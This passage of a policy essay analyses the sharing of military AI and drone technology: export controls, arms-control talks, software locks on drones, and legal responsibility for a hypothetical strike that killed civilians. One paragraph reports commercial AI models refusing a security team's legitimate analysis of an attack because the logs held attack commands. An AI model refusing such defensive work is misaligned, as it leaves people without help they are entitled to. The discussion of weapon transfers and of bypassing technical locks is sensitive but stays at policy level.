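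Ukraine's rising interception rate fits the idea that the defence catches up, but it does not show the effect of quantity alone, because the defence ministry credited new air defence systems and improvements to older ones. The defence's later advantage also depends on defenders paying for protection, so a country that gets an interceptor design is no safer until it builds interceptors. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses the need to pay for protection in cybersecurity.

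### Pushing users to less supervised suppliers

Restriction can also push users to unsupervised suppliers. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that when governments restrict AI models without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smugglers, and governments see less of how the models are used. Gomes expects a subsidised, monitored service to make more users visible to governments, though not those determined to avoid oversight. Gomes would prefer to let the weights circulate and build checks into the chips that run them.

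The evidence shows that people get round restrictions, but it is much weaker on whether restrictions backfire. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a survey of cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent said their organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned public AI tools. Neither figure shows how many people gave up because of the restrictions, or whether those who got round them did more harm.

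Commey describes a case in which restrictions hindered a defender. In July 2026 AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Nobody measured how long the refusals delayed the team, and one incident cannot show how common the problem is.

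### Interceptor drones

Ukraine's interceptor drones cost about $1,000 each. Livingstone (2026) reported in *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* that the defending forces used more than 800 Patriot missiles in three days of the war with Iran, which Zelensky said was more than Ukraine had received in four years. Kullab and Arhirova (2026) reported in *The U.S. and Gulf states have made repeated requests* that the United States and Gulf states repeatedly asked for Ukrainian interceptors while Kyiv's wartime export ban was in force. Ukraine was still not selling in mid-April, according to Matviienko (2026) in *The Red Tape of Ukraine’s Semi-Open Arms Exports*.

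This looks like a clear case of withholding that delayed friends. Russia was already meeting the interceptors in the air, so the ban hid little from it. But the ban kept interceptors for Ukraine's own defence, a benefit that Commey's model leaves out because copying an AI model does not use up the original. The Gulf states also had a substitute in APKWS, an American guided rocket. A defence editor quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Barriers at every turn* (2026) said it accounted for most of the drones shot down there, so the Gulf states probably lost less by waiting than the number of Patriots suggests.

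On 28 April Zelensky announced that Ukraine would open arms exports through "drone deals", though not to every country (Vakulina, 2026, *Ukraine says it will open arms exports with 'Drone Deals'*). By late August Ukraine had signed ten-year deals with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Washington Institute's *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership*.

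Access to Ukrainian interceptors did not immediately protect the Emirates. They won exclusive rights in the Gulf to interceptors from the Ukrainian firm Skyfall, but a critical shortage of operators and incomplete integration held up the first deliveries, according to Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026). In The News' *Ukraine must tighten rules on drone exports*, Zelensky says he told one company that its sales "will not work without our soldiers". Ukraine also needs those soldiers at home, so sending them abroad leaves fewer for its own defence.

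The ban also pushed some business out of the government's sight, as Gomes would predict. OSW's *Exports under special supervision* (2026) reports that some Ukrainian firms began making interceptors abroad, "behind the state's back" in Zelensky's words, and that he warned they could lose state contracts.

Russia adapted to Ukraine's interceptors without needing their designs. It built jet-powered drones that are harder for cheap interceptors to catch (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*). It used more than 2,500 of them in August, and Ukraine was testing four new interceptors in response (Murdoch 2026, *Ukraine is testing four new drone interceptors as Russia floods its skies*). On 30 September Ukraine's air force reported that it had shot down or jammed a record 84 percent of the jet-powered drones (NV, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian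 jet Shahed drones*). If an interceptor design had been published, Russian engineers might have learned slightly sooner how fast their drones had to fly. The greater danger of publishing a design is probably that an armed group would use it against helicopters.

### Attack drones

Secrecy about attack drone designs would delay Russia even less, because it already builds such drones in large numbers. Murdoch reports that one new variant, the Geran-4 Seeker, uses machine vision to find its target. Experts cited in Meduza's *Russia’s new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026) call Russia's drone programme "critically dependent" on Chinese components. Interrupting the supply of those parts would therefore slow Russia more than withholding designs.

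Commey considers a state that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the capability takes nothing from that state, so it is worth doing only if the misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose. For attack drones, the main reason for secrecy is the armed groups in the Goldilocks zone. Publishing a tested guidance program would help Myanmar's rebels, for example, far more than Russia. Ukraine's allies don't need the program to be public, since they can buy a module or license a design.

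### Annotated data

Withholding labelled battlefield footage can delay an ally longer than it delays an enemy. Russian companies can photograph Russian tanks themselves, so Ukraine's labelled frames of those tanks would add little to Russia's training data. Britain is not fighting Russia, so it collects almost no such footage. It can use exercises, captured vehicles and computer-generated images, but these are poor substitutes for millions of real battlefield frames.

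Russian engineers could still use the collection to guess what Ukraine's models are likely to miss, by checking which vehicles, angles and camouflage it covers. Armed groups fighting the many armies that use Soviet-designed vehicles could also train recognition models on the frames if the collection were published.

How quickly the data ages also matters. If a new kind of cage on Russian tanks stays common for two months, as assumed earlier, then at Commey's baseline rates the adversary has an 85 percent chance of still lacking a substitute by then, and the ally has an 89 percent chance. Over so short a time, secrecy keeps the data from almost everyone who must find another source. Russia doesn't need one, since it built the cages and can photograph them on the first day.

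## Export rules, treaties and technical locks when the weapon is partly code

A government that shares a weapon with its allies needs a way to keep others from getting it. Export law does this reasonably well for a missile, which can be in only one place at a time. It works less well for a drone that depends on software, because people can copy the software, retrain it or put it on the internet.

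### How export law follows a missile

Suppose an American company wants to sell 200 anti-tank missiles to a friendly army. Four checks apply:

1. *Licence.* The company tells the State Department what it is selling, to whom and through which intermediaries. The department can refuse or add conditions.
2. *Named end user.* The buyer signs a certificate stating who will use the missiles and for what.
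3. *Limits on re-export.* The buyer promises not to pass the missiles on without American consent.
4. *Inspection.* American officials may visit the buyer before the sale to make sure it exists, and return later to compare the missiles in the depot with their records.

People evade these checks. Control Arms' *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026) links arms brokering to shell companies, routes through countries with weak oversight, and false papers. An inspector who counts 190 missiles where there should be 200 still knows that ten are missing, but an inspection can't show whether someone has copied a guidance program, because the original stays where it should be.

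### The parts of a drone under American law

The United States controls exports mainly through two sets of regulations. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and the software and technical data that belong to them. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods with military uses, such as the Nvidia computer in Russia's V2U drone. If an American company made the Vyriy-10, the two would apply roughly like this:

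| Part | Passed privately to a foreign firm | Once published |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack drone | Needs an arms licence | Nobody can publish an object, only its drawings |
| Motors, battery, ordinary camera | Usually no licence, except for embargoed countries and some military users | Same as for the complete drone |
| Flight code such as Betaflight | No licence, because it is already public | Outside the rules |
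| Guidance module | Needs an arms licence if made for a weapon | The code is outside the rules if its release was lawful |
| Recognition weights | Need an arms licence if made for a weapon | Outside the rules if their release was lawful |
| Annotated footage | Depends on whether it is classified or counts as technical data | Outside the rules if its release was lawful |

The EAR do not cover "published" software, which is software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. Posting it on an open website is enough. Betaflight and ArduPilot therefore need no export licence, whoever downloads them, although sanctions may still bar Americans from dealing with some of those people.

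The ITAR are stricter. They exempt information in the public domain, such as material held in libraries, disclosed in patents or approved for release by the responsible government agency, but the State Department has long held that posting controlled technical data online without approval is itself an illegal export.

The State Department applied this view in 2013 to Defense Distributed, a Texas group that had posted files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. It told the group to take the files down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites. In 2020, after years of lawsuits, the government moved such files to the EAR and wrote an exception under which a file that a machine can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver stays under control even after someone has posted it online.

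The exemption for published code is therefore a policy choice that a government can narrow. A similar exception for drone guidance would be harder to write, because the gun file can only make part of a gun, while software that uses a camera to follow a truck can also film a cyclist. The rule would apply only to people whom American courts can punish, and they would probably challenge it as a limit on free speech.

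Whether software needs a US export licence depends largely on what its developer made it for. Weights trained to find tanks for a weapon need one, while a public model that counts cars for a traffic survey does not. A foreign company can download the traffic model and train it at home on its own pictures of tanks, which gives it a tank detector without any controlled item leaving the United States.

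American law restricts technical help more tightly than it restricts freely available software. Under the ITAR, helping a foreign force use or adapt a weapon is a "defense service" that needs approval, and this can apply even if the helper uses only public information. An American engineer may need permission to show a foreign unit how to fit free software to its attack drones, even though the unit could download the software without it.

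### A threshold for model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted published weights, and also closed models weaker than the best published one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. That July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open-weight models.

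Even if it had been in force, the rule would not have covered drone guidance software. If a small recognition model needs 10 billion operations to process a frame and three times as many to train on it, training on 5 million frames a hundred times would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, almost seven million times fewer than the threshold. Computing power indicates fairly well which language models are the most capable, but it is a poor way to identify software that can hit a truck.

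Private parties still need a licence under the EAR to send the Russian army almost anything the regulations cover, including a model that its developer has kept closed.

### What the international lists leave out

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each state then makes its own licensing decisions. The group's General Software Note exempts software in the public domain, and the European Union has copied the note into its dual-use rules. Removing the exemption for drone software would require the consent of every member, including Russia. China and Iran, which make many of the drones and parts in question, are not members.

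The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of 35 states founded in 1987, sorts missiles and drones by range and payload. Members normally refuse to export any that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, roughly what an early nuclear warhead required. They decide case by case on drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller load. This group includes the Shahed and its American copy LUCAS, which carry about 50 and 18 kilograms over much longer distances. Russia's V2U, with a range of 80 kilometres, is below both thresholds, as are FPV drones.

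The United States has been loosening its reading of these limits. In 2020 it decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in the less restricted group. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed fighter jets. Both changes help companies that sell aircraft the size of the Reaper, which cost tens of millions of dollars, but don't affect sales of a $448 drone, because the regime never restricted it.

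Payload has also become a worse measure of danger. A heavy warhead makes up for poor aim, so terminal guidance reduces the need for one. By American estimates, Ukraine's 117 small drones destroyed about ten aircraft in Operation Spiderweb. None of the drones came near the regime's limits.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, is the only legally binding one of these agreements. Before a member exports arms, it must assess the risk that they will contribute to serious violations of the laws of war or human rights, and refuse the export if that risk is "overriding". According to Control Arms, the assessment covers the recipient's past conduct and current conditions.

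The Arms Trade Treaty covers eight kinds of weapon, from battle tanks to small arms, along with their ammunition. It also covers parts, if the exporter supplies them in a form that lets the recipient assemble one of these weapons. Software, drawings and training data are not on the list. It is unclear whether the treaty covers small drones, because its categories come from a United Nations register designed for larger weapons. The United States signed the treaty but announced in 2019 that it would not join, and Russia never signed.

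### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Because these talks concern which weapons are acceptable at all, they could in principle fill some of the gaps in export law.

An expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, the GGE on LAWS, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible rules. Under its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law.

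This would have stopped very little of the sharing in Ukraine. The draft defined an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator. A file of model weights or a set of labelled pictures does not meet that definition on its own. Most weapons also have some lawful use. A drone that attacks anything shaped like a tank might be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a town, so a state could still have exported it.

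Even this provision was dropped. It seems to have been paragraph 34 of the draft that the group discussed in its last week, and the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, deleted that paragraph on 3 September 2026. The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his reasons. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and replacing it with "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia said it would have welcomed something on the risks of transfer and diversion.

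The group adopted its report at the end of that week. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, and to predictability and traceability. Those references came closest to dealing with code. Armies and companies share software mostly while developing a weapon, and investigators need traceability to find out which version of a model selected a target.

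The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because armed groups might acquire or modify them. A state could comply by giving its drones a recognition model that has not been trained to identify people. But someone who has the unprotected weights can train the model to do so using labelled pictures of soldiers. This is one reason it is hard to separate rules on what these weapons may target from rules on transferring them.

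The member states ended a week of talks on 21 November by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but they left open whether it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

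The experts can restore the paragraph on transfer, and the chair said when he deleted it that it might return in later negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block it, and Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). No draft so far has covered the transfer of code, data or model weights.

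Other routes avoid the veto. SIPRI notes that the UN General Assembly does not need consensus, and that states negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN altogether. Such a treaty could bind its members even if the largest makers of autonomous weapons did not join. But it might not hold in wartime. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia.

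Voluntary agreements have done no better recently. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, reports that only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration of the latest summit on responsible military AI, and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel were among those that refused. Hiebert wants medium-sized powers to write a code of conduct anyway and keep it ready until the military powers see its value. That seems sensible, though the code would do little to control transfers until the main exporters joined.

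### Why the nuclear precedent fits badly

People who want controls on military AI often point to nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives a good reason: no other field has such a long record of enemies agreeing to limits and then checking compliance.

Their best example comes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, without opening the missiles or relying on the Soviet Union's word.

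Fujimoto and Benz admit that this would be hard to repeat with AI. Private companies lead its development, rather than governments as with nuclear weapons. AI is also digital, while nuclear weapons need large physical plants. It changes so fast that a negotiated limit may be out of date before anyone signs it. Most importantly, AI has no accepted equivalent of the neutron detector, because researchers cannot yet examine a model and prove to everyone's satisfaction what it will do.

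Small drones make checking even harder. A drone whose pilot must confirm each target can have the same frame, camera and computer as one that attacks on its own. An inspector could read the software, but the army could replace it the next day. Ukraine alone uses about 9,000 drones a day, far too many to inspect.

Nuclear controls work mainly by restricting material. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The bomb did not spread as a result, because anyone who wanted to build one still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which come from plants that inspectors can watch. Drone software is information, like the article, but a drone needs nothing as scarce as plutonium, since it uses the same kinds of motors, batteries and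 cameras as millions of toys and phones.

Nuclear history still offers some modest ideas. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time may not be right for formal limits on AI. They describe confidence-building measures, in which states tell one another about their systems to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Russia and Ukraine are unlikely to do this while they are fighting. Even nuclear limits depend on political relations. New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

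### Locks that stay with the weapon

If law cannot follow the software, the maker can try to build some control into it. Five kinds of lock are possible:

- *Signed software.* The maker adds a digital signature that nobody else can produce. The drone's computer checks the signature when it starts and refuses any program that someone has altered. This can stop a recipient from removing a safeguard, such as a rule that the pilot must confirm each target.
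- *Software tied to one device.* The maker encrypts the weights so that only the chip in a particular drone can read them. Copied to another drone, the file is useless.
- *Expiring licences.* The software stops working unless the supplier renews its permission, so stolen drones go out of use after a while.
- *Location limits.* The drone refuses to arm itself outside an agreed area.
- *Training without access to raw data.* A company trains its model on a platform that keeps the footage, as on Avengers Labs. Alternatively, each ally can train on its own footage at home and send the others only the changes to the weights.

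The December draft in Geneva included some of the same measures, such as limits on the area and duration of an attack and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. A treaty could therefore require technical locks, but it would have to specify who controls them.

Each lock has a military drawback. With seven-day licences, a brigade cut off from its network for ten days would be left with drones that do not work. Thirty-day licences would let it keep fighting, but would also let anyone who captured its drones use them for up to a month. Location limits depend on a reliable position fix, and both armies in Ukraine jam and fake satellite navigation signals. Drones that could not arm without a reliable fix would be useless over much of the front, but allowing them to arm without one would defeat the limit.

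Locks also give the supplier power over its ally. A supplier might stop an ally's drones from arming in places where it disapproves of the fighting, much as SpaceX tried to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink. The more tightly a lock controls transfers, the more the buyer has to trust the supplier not to interfere with its operations. A buyer that fears such interference will ask for the keys or the source code.

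The strictest technical lock is for the developer to keep the model and provide access only through the cloud, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon's classified work. A drone that has lost its radio link then cannot use the model, but an officer can still ask the model for a list of targets and enter them into a drone by hand.

None of these locks restrains someone who has the unprotected code or weights. A lock works because a particular computer checks a signature, date or position before running the software, and anyone with an unprotected copy can run it on a computer that makes no such check. The supplier's own engineers could do this, as could a thief who breaks into its servers or an ally that insisted on receiving the source code. Locks can protect the software on thousands of drones in the field, but the supplier still has to guard the original code and weights.

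### Combining law and locks

For finished drones, the best arrangement is probably an ordinary export licence combined with signed software tied to the device. An ally's arms company has engineers who might break the lock, but it could lose its business if it violates the licence. A militia that captures a crate of drones will ignore the licence, but it will have trouble breaking the lock. Licences that expire suit training and exercises better than combat, unless the renewal period is long.

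Production abroad needs a different safeguard, because the supplier cannot see how many drones a foreign factory makes. Ukraine has licensed its Octopus interceptor for production in Britain. It could in principle give the factory the drawings but send the guidance software separately for each drone, encrypted for a chip whose number the factory has reported. Any extra drones the factory built in secret would then lack guidance software. Britain might reasonably object that a Russian missile could destroy the Ukrainian office that sends the software. The two governments could set up a second office in Britain, but Ukraine would then lose some of its control.

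A platform that keeps battlefield footage from leaving solves only part of the problem, because companies still take away the models they train on it. The government that owns the data could extend the licence to the model, naming who may use it and banning them from passing the weights to anyone else. It could also require the company to deliver the model only in encrypted form, inside a finished product. That would be hard to enforce against a dishonest company, but most of the firms that Ukraine admits want to be admitted again, which gives them a reason to comply.

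Some allies will accept none of these locks, because they want to maintain and change the weapon without asking. The supplier then has to rely on the licence, the ally's promise not to re-export and its own judgement of the ally. Britain had little more to rely on when it gave the magnetron to the United States.

Most of these arrangements cannot work once software is published, because there is no named end user to sign a certificate, there is no depot to inspect, and any computer can read the weights. Most export rules also exempt software once it is public. A government can still act before publication by classifying the work or forbidding its contractors to release it. Afterwards, it can try to control the hardware, as Russell proposed, or restrict how people use the software. The law against attacking civilians applies whether an army uses free software or a licensed missile.

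## Who decides and who answers when a shared system kills

Suppose an army defending its country against an invasion uses a drone whose parts come from several sources. A company in an allied country built the airframe, and volunteers around the world wrote the autopilot, which anyone may download. A foreign company supplied the guidance module and trained the recognition model on labelled footage that another country's defence ministry had collected in an earlier war.

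As delivered, the module follows whatever vehicle the pilot picks. The army insisted on access to the settings, and its engineers change one setting so that the drone can patrol alone and attack any towed gun it recognises. One evening the drone crosses the border, jamming cuts its radio link, and it dives on a tractor pulling a long irrigation pipe, killing six farm workers.

| Contributor | What it knew | What it could change | What it could stop |
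|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe company | That the drone would carry explosives | The frame and wiring | Later deliveries |
| Autopilot volunteers | Nothing about this army or drone | Later versions of their code | Nothing |
| Module company | Who the buyer was, and how often the model took pipes for guns | The model and its settings before delivery | Updates and later deliveries |
| Ministry that owned the footage | What the frames showed and which company used them | Which frames the company could use | The company's access |
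| The army | The area, the season and the new setting | Everything on the drone | The launch, and the flight until jamming cut the link |

Sharing the system left the decision with the army, which alone could have prevented this flight, but it split the knowledge needed to decide well between the army and the module company. Suppose the model flags 95 of every 100 towed guns and 10 of every 100 towed pipes. At the front where the ministry filmed its footage, 90 of every 100 long objects behind a vehicle were guns, so 99 percent of the alarms were correct. Over farmland in the irrigation season, only 5 in 100 are guns. The model then flags about 5 guns and 10 pipes, so two in three alarms are false. The module company knew the error rates and the army knew the farmland, but nobody had combined the two.

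### Rules on human judgement stay with the sender

If the module company is American, the military of its home country has detailed rules for such a weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The armed services must test weapons under realistic conditions and certify that operators are trained. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area must stop the attack or get further input from the operator.

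The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack, although even senior officers have misunderstood this. In 2021 a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that policy required a human in the decision cycle, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected him.

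As delivered, the module would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the directive's review by senior officials, because a pilot selects the target and the software supplies only terminal guidance. With the new setting, the operator would name only a type of target, "any towed gun," which the directive does not count as selecting a target. An American unit that wanted this setting would therefore need three senior officials to approve it before formal development and again before use, unless the deputy secretary waived the review for urgent military need.

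The foreign army needs none of these approvals. The directive applies only to the Defense Department, and Harvard's Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't cover even the CIA. For sales abroad, the directive requires officials to follow existing rules on technology security and disclosure to foreign governments, but it does not require the buyer to adopt American testing or training. Human Rights Watch (2023) warned that the United States would lose exclusive control of such weapons once they left the country. A sales contract could require the buyer to keep a pilot in charge of choosing targets, but someone would have to write that clause and check that the buyer obeyed it.

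Test results are of limited use to a new owner, as the irrigation pipes example shows, and training may be harder to pass on than hardware. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft under human supervision. Paul Scharre writes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that automation contributed to the operators' failure to understand what the system was doing. Those operators belonged to the army that had bought Patriot and trained people to use it. A foreign crew with a day's instruction on an altered module would probably understand its system less well.

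Allies have no common standard of human control to attach to the drone. According to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's main policy document refers to "appropriate human oversight", NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a group of 42 states wants "meaningful human control". None of these phrases settles whether choosing a patrol area is enough.

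The Pentagon has meanwhile become more impatient with its own procedures. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could perhaps waive parts of it. The strategy also calls for interfaces that let outsiders fit new parts without the main contractor's help. This is useful for an army, but the original maker may never learn that someone has replaced the model it tested.

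In June President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that American forces depend on. Any army would want the same guarantee from its suppliers, but that guarantee would prevent the module company from switching off the remaining drones after the farm strike. The memorandum's passage on accountability covers free speech, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy, but does not mention foreign civilians.

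In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would protect civilians in host countries, whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory, and who was working on civilian harm. The Pentagon appears not to have published the updated directive yet. A Senate committee has drafted more detailed rules, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their path through Congress as uncertain.

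### Legal review after a change of software

An army that flies a drone with shared AI still has to obey the laws of war. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews anyway, including when American forces modify a weapon.

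The army therefore had to review the drone when buying it. The delivered version would probably have passed, because a pilot chose each target. The new setting effectively made it a different weapon, though the hardware stayed the same. Article 36 does not mention modifications, but the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews covers changes that alter how a weapon functions. Otherwise a state could avoid the rule by altering a weapon after buying it.

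Legal reviews can't keep up with frequent updates. If a company retrains its model every two weeks and a review takes three months, the lawyers will finish about six versions behind. In the senior review required by Directive 3000.09, officials avoid this problem by approving a range of uses. They have to review the system again only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved. Retraining the model to recognise a new cage on the same tanks would probably stay within that range, while letting the drone choose its own targets would not. Lowering the confidence required for an attack from 95 to 80 percent is harder to classify, and a commander short of ammunition may call it a minor adjustment.

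A review by the sender's government would have been less likely to catch the danger. The Red Cross's commentary on Article 36 accepts that a state need not foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. Reviewers may also look at the finished drone and treat the recognition model as an accessory. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that target-selection software should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the module company's government took that view and also used the module, its lawyers would have a reason to ask whether the training footage included any farms, but they still would not know where the foreign army planned to fly.

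### The officer who approved the setting

The most obvious person to blame is the officer who approved the change. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, and so is launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. Some tribunals have also accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt. An officer who sincerely believed that the drone would hit only guns may have been careless, but carelessness alone is usually not enough for a conviction.

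Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits the farm strike badly because a drone is not a subordinate that can commit a crime, and if the crew also acted in good faith, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

Suppose a survivor's video showing the pipe reaches the brigade the next morning, and the crews launch a second strike with the same setting that evening. They and their commander would now know what the drone can do, so prosecutors would have a much better case for recklessness by the crews and for command responsibility above them.

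The army's state may be responsible from the first strike. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and a state can break that rule even if no one had a guilty mind. The state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation. Blaming the foreign model would be a poor defence, because the army could have tested the drone over farmland before changing the setting. Survivors might still struggle to collect compensation, since foreign courts generally cannot hear claims against a state for its army's wartime acts.

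### The countries that supplied the parts

A state that helps another state break international law can share responsibility. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the helper must know the circumstances of the wrongful act, and the act must also be wrongful if the helper committed it. The help need not be essential. The commission's commentary adds that the helper must have meant to facilitate the wrongful act, but lawyers dispute this requirement because it makes the rule very narrow.

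The government that licensed the module knew it was for a war. It didn't know about the new setting or the irrigation pipes, so a claim against it would fail for lack of knowledge, without any need to examine its intentions. The ministry that owned the footage knew only that a company was training a gun detector. The airframe company's government knew the type of drone, but the airframe did not cause the mistake. The volunteers are not a state, so Article 16 does not apply to them.

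A 2007 ruling by the International Court of Justice shows how hard it can be to prove knowledge. Serbia had armed and paid the Bosnian Serb forces that committed genocide at Srebrenica. The court did not find Serbia complicit, because the evidence did not establish that its leaders supplied aid fully aware that the forces would use it for genocide. The court was applying the Genocide Convention, but it used Article 16 as a guide. It did find that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, for which awareness of a serious risk was enough.

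The laws of war may contain a similar duty based on risk. In Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, states promise to "respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. The Red Cross takes this to mean that a state must not supply weapons if it expects, from the facts or from past behaviour, that the recipient will use them to violate the conventions. The United States denies that the article creates duties about what other states do. On the Red Cross's reading, the module company's government would probably not have to stop deliveries after the farm strike alone, but it probably would after five such strikes in a month with no change to the setting.

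Pooled supplies make it harder for a supplier to act on a known risk. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 arms export licences for Israel, citing a clear risk that Israeli forces might use the items in serious violations of the laws of war. It exempted parts that British firms sent to the international pool for the F-35 fighter, saying it could not keep them from Israel without disrupting the whole programme. In June 2025 the High Court declined to overrule the government. That October the Dutch Supreme Court told the Dutch government to reassess a licence for F-35 parts. If several armies drew guidance modules from one stock, a supplier might have to cut off all of them to cut off one.

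Individual suppliers can go to prison if there is strong evidence that they knew how their products would be used. Dutch courts convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government a chemical that Iraq used to make mustard gas. Someone who ships tons of such a chemical to a country at war knows far more about its likely use than someone who publishes autopilot software.

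These rules give suppliers a reason not to ask questions. If the module company requests reports of every mistaken attack, it will soon know enough to be partly responsible for the next one, while a competitor that never asks can plead ignorance. Governments could remove that advantage by making incident reports a condition of the export licence.

### What the autopilot's authors wanted

ArduPilot's developers have tried to keep their project away from weapons. Their code of conduct forbids contributors from intentionally modifying the code to support weapons, and from designing, testing or using armed systems that they know run it. In a forum thread called *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, someone replied that military use was regrettable and that the development team had voted for this position some years earlier. ArduPilot has since told contributors who write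 code with AI tools that the tools must never generate anything that supports weapons.

The policy applies only to contributors. The licence lets everyone else run the program for any purpose, including attacks such as Operation Spiderweb.

The project's founders sounded astonished by the attack. "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," Chris Anderson wrote, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) quotes another co-creator, Jason Short: "I just wanted to make flying robots." Short added that he would not have predicted the outcome in a million years. It is fair to say that a hobbyist could not have foreseen this when the project started, but anyone who publishes an autopilot now knows that armies may use it.

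The developers could not add a ban on military use and remain open source, because the usual definition of open source forbids restrictions on how people use a program. Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-technology organisation OpenUK, told Hamill that Russia could equally use ArduPilot, that lawmakers should decide which uses are acceptable, and that laws override licences.

Licences that forbid military use, as Llama's did, have had little visible effect. No court seems to have enforced such a ban against an armed force. A program's author would first have to learn that a secret weapon contained it. In the United States, an author whose copyright the government infringes can claim money but cannot get a court order to stop the use. The German company Bitmanagement sued after the US Navy copied its 3D graphics program onto hundreds of thousands of computers, and got $154,400, an amount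 unlikely to deter a military from using a drone.

Companies that sell physical parts have slightly more power over who uses their products. Holybro, which makes flight controllers for drones, says in its *Code of Conduct* that it will not sell its products for use in weapons. It can cancel a suspicious order, although a reseller may still get the same parts by claiming a plausible civilian use, such as crop surveys. ArduPilot's developers have no orders to cancel, because anyone can download the software.

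### Sparrow's responsibility gap

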